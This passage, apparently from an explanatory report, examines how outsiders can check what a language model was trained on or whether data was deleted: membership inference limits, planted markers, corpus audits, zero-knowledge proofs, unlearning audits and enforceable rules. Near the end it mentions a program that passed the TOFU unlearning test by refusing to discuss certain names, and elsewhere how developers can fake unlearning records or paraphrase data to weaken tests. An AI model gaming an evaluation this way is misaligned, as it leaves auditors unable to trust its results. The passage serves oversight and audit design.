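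Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured these rates under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the open model OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. As a reference model, they used the original OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on the same data apart from the insertions. No real claimant would have such a model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the previously unseen documents inserted once. At those rates, 79% of its positive results are correct if half of the tested documents were in the training data, but fewer than 1% are correct if only one in 500 was.

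The test worked much better on repeated documents and on collections. It caught about 79% of documents that appeared eight times, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. For a collection, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper could use this test if it had held back comparable articles at random before publishing the rest and had a closely matched reference model. With only the public version of OLMo from before the final stage as a reference, the test needed 87 pairs.

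Without matched documents, related text can distort the result. Training on other scientific papers made it easier for the model to predict papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted. This effect was almost twice as large as that of including the paper itself.

Near copies cause an even bigger error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned models on news articles and set their test to a 1% false-positive rate using articles with no near copies in the training data. The test then flagged 99.7% of articles that were not in the training data but had near copies there. Whether these flags count as errors depends on the rule being enforced. A newspaper that claims a developer copied its website would be wrong if the text came from a syndicated version elsewhere. Someone who wants private information kept out of the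 model has reason to complain whichever copy was used.

A developer could also weaken membership tests by rewriting texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that nine such tests became much weaker when models were fine-tuned on paraphrases that kept the meaning.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that a claimant can't state a false-positive rate without knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company can find this out. Comparing the disputed text with newer texts doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in topic and style. Even a comparison with unpublished drafts can mislead. In the paper's hypothetical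 example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about him.

The objection is convincing for a single document and a closed model. It is weaker for the collections in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, where documents were chosen for training by coin flip and the researchers could train the comparison model. A claimant in court will rarely have a randomly chosen collection or be able to train a comparison model.

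### Planted marker texts

A publisher can build the random choice into its own text. Suppose it adds a random nine-digit number to each article, somewhere that web crawlers will read it but people won't. Later it asks how probable the model finds the real number compared with the other numbers it might have drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has no advantage, so

false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

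where |X| is the number of possibilities and the publisher makes an accusation only if the real number ranks among the top k. A publisher that compares the real number with 9,999 random alternatives and finds it in first place has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong. The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data, but it does require token probabilities or some other way of ranking the numbers.

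Random digits are also easy for a developer's cleaning software to remove. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses plausible passages about an invented entity. The model's memory of these passages survived later training, and the publisher can test for it by asking the model ordinary questions. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its markers stayed detectable when the text was fully paraphrased, with a ranking score above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

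Markers help only people who control the text and plan ahead. They can't help with a novel that has been online for ten years, and the plumber can't put them on 300 pages that belong to other people. A positive result shows only that the model trained on a marked copy, not how much of the article anyone could extract. A negative result is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text if the marker appeared only once or twice.

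### Inspecting the data

An auditor who has the training corpus can often search it instead of using statistical tests. A search for the plumber's number shows how many documents contain it. The filter's logs should show which documents it removed, when, and under which rule. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

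To check for material that a search would miss, the auditor has to read a random sample of documents. If 3,000 documents contain nothing forbidden, the share of forbidden documents in the whole corpus is probably below 0.1%. In a corpus of a billion documents, that could still be a million forbidden documents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of sources can't show whether a particular page was included. To check that, an auditor needs the corpus itself and some assurance that it is the one the developer used.

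*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A formula turns the whole dataset into a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character would change the entire order. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor tests whether each checkpoint does this for the data that supposedly came just before it. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor repeats it and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

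The new checks add about 1.3% to the cost of training, plus the cost of repeating any stretches. In tests on a small model, they detected that a developer had secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one stretch. Choi and colleagues say that the method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. It would miss an addition as small as the plumber's 300 pages.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

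Developers who refuse to hand over their data and weights could, in principle, still prove that a model was trained on an approved dataset. They would use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.

Proving that a model was trained as claimed still takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with only 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps, the number Google used for VaultGemma, would take about 2.8 years. Verifying differential privacy would also require this kind of proof, because it is a property of the training procedure. Another system took 100 hours to prove that a model with 41,000 parameters had been trained with differential privacy.

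Proofs take less time to generate for small updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) restricts training to a small set of added weights. Proving each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days.

Liang and colleagues instead prove a finished model's score on a text that the auditor chooses. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that makes it impossible to swap the weights later. The auditor reveals the text only after that. For a text of 512 tokens, the researchers estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

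A regulator could check that a model has almost no chance of continuing a certain page of a novel without ever receiving the weights. The developer would commit to a specific model and prove its prediction error on the page, which gives the probability that the model would write that text. The proof wouldn't show what the model had trained on, and the regulator would need a separate proof that the committed model is the one the public uses.

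### Whether a deletion took place

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that nobody can verify unlearning by looking at the final weights, because different datasets can produce practically the same weights. Each training step averages the effect of many examples, so a developer can often find a batch without the disputed example that would have had almost the same effect as the batch that contained it. By substituting such batches throughout the training record, the developer can present a plausible history in which the example never appeared, and claim to have unlearned it without changing the weights. They conclude that unlearning is only well defined as a procedure, and that an auditor has to check whether the developer carried it out.

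Choi and colleagues' fixed data order is a partial answer, because a developer who must train in an order determined by the dataset can't choose convenient batches afterwards. It works only if the developer adopted it before training began.

The argument is about which examples a developer used, so it doesn't prevent anyone from testing whether a fact remains. Deeb and Roger's test can still expose a fact that was only suppressed, regardless of the developer's records. After a deletion request, an auditor therefore needs to check both that the developer carried out the promised procedure and that known tests no longer find the fact, because a developer could follow the procedure honestly and the tests could still find it.

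### What each inspector can establish

| Inspector | What the developer must disclose | What the inspector can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The model's answers | That the model gives out a text or fact; with a planted marker, that it trained on the marked copy | Whether other prompts would work |
| Regulator with the weights | The weights and the software to run them | The probability of a chosen text after a chosen prompt; whether a fact returns in a relearning test | Which documents the developer used; whether an untried test would find the fact |
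| Auditor with the training data | The corpus and the filter logs; also code and checkpoints, to confirm that the corpus is the real one | Whether a text or number was in the data, and how often | Small undisclosed additions; what the model learned or worked out |

The regulator and the auditor would each do better if they also had the other's access. If a search of the corpus finds the plumber's phone number 300 times and a private person's number twice, the regulator knows which number to test first. A fact found in the weights but not in the corpus suggests that the developer has left something out of the corpus, or that the model inferred the fact from the remaining text.

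Of those who might check compliance, users have the least access but often the best reason to look. They also know things that the others don't, such as an old address or a nickname. A regulator can use their complaints to decide what to test.

### Filters, damages and destruction

A developer's quickest response to a complaint is an output filter, a program that checks the model's answers and blocks a specific name, number or passage. A filter can take effect the same day and costs little, but it doesn't change the weights.

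Filters also block too much or too little. In December 2024 OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly stopped ChatGPT from writing the name "David Mayer", which many people share. A filter that looks for exact passages can let through the near-verbatim copies described earlier. A regulator can test a filter through the public service, but the 3/n bound limits what it can conclude from a clean result.

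The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, mostly relies on controls over outputs and use to prevent models from reproducing protected content. Developers who sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content. They also commit to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against them in the documentation. A developer could meet both commitments even if the model's weights still stored the text of a novel.

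Copyright damages give developers a strong reason to filter their data before training, though they don't change the weights of a model that has already been trained. American law allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Those claims were about how the company obtained the books, so the authors didn't need to prove what its models had memorized.

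A court can go further. The US Copyright Act allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model if they accept that it is a copy of the works it has memorized. In a 2021 case outside copyright, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with its users' pictures. Destroying a large language model over six songs would be far harder to justify, because all its users would lose it. An order to retrain without the songs by a certain date would be more proportionate, and an auditor could check compliance by searching the new corpus.

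An order that only requires the songs to be gone from the model is difficult to enforce. Suppose GEMA tested a revised Suno model with 176 attempts per song, the most it made for any song in the Munich case, and no attempt reproduced a song. GEMA could conclude only that the probability of reproducing a given song was below about 1.7% per attempt. To learn more, it would need many more attempts or access to the weights.

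A court order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Meta withdrew Llama 3.1 70B from its website, every existing copy could still reproduce *Harry Potter*, with no filter to stop it. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, since anyone can calculate probabilities or run a relearning test. They are also the hardest to correct, so a check is of little use unless it takes place before release.

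### Rules that an inspector could check

Many current rules require something that no inspector can confirm. The table shows how a legislator or court could reword four of them.

| Rule | Difficulty | Wording that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model must not contain this book | No test proves absence | Given any 50 tokens of the book, the model has less than a 0.1% chance of writing the next 50, with up to five edits, by a named method |
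| The developer must not train on this text | Outsiders can't see the data, and membership tests are unreliable | The developer keeps the corpus and filter logs, and an auditor can search them for the text and near copies |
| The developer must erase this person's data from the model | Unlearning may only suppress it | The developer blocks the data within days, removes it from the corpus, and retires the old model by a stated date |
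| The likelihood of extracting personal data must be insignificant | The rule gives no number | The rule states the prompts, the number of attempts, the access allowed and the highest acceptable rate for any one person |

The first and last of these permit some leakage, but so does the present wording, since nobody can detect a violation that is rare enough. A stated limit at least makes clear how much risk the law accepts, and it can be stricter for a home address than for a line of poetry.

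Developers can train their models to pass a fixed test. The program that scored almost perfectly on TOFU by refusing to discuss certain names shows how easy this can be. A regulator could address this by following the order of events in Liang and colleagues' proof. It would publish the type of test and the pass mark, wait until the developer had committed to a particular set of weights, and only then choose the passages, people and prompts.

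Rules on facts stored in a database are easier to check, because an auditor can see whether an entry has been deleted. But in the deletion audit described earlier, neighboring entries sometimes supplied the same answer, so the auditor should also ask the system the question that the deleted entry answered.
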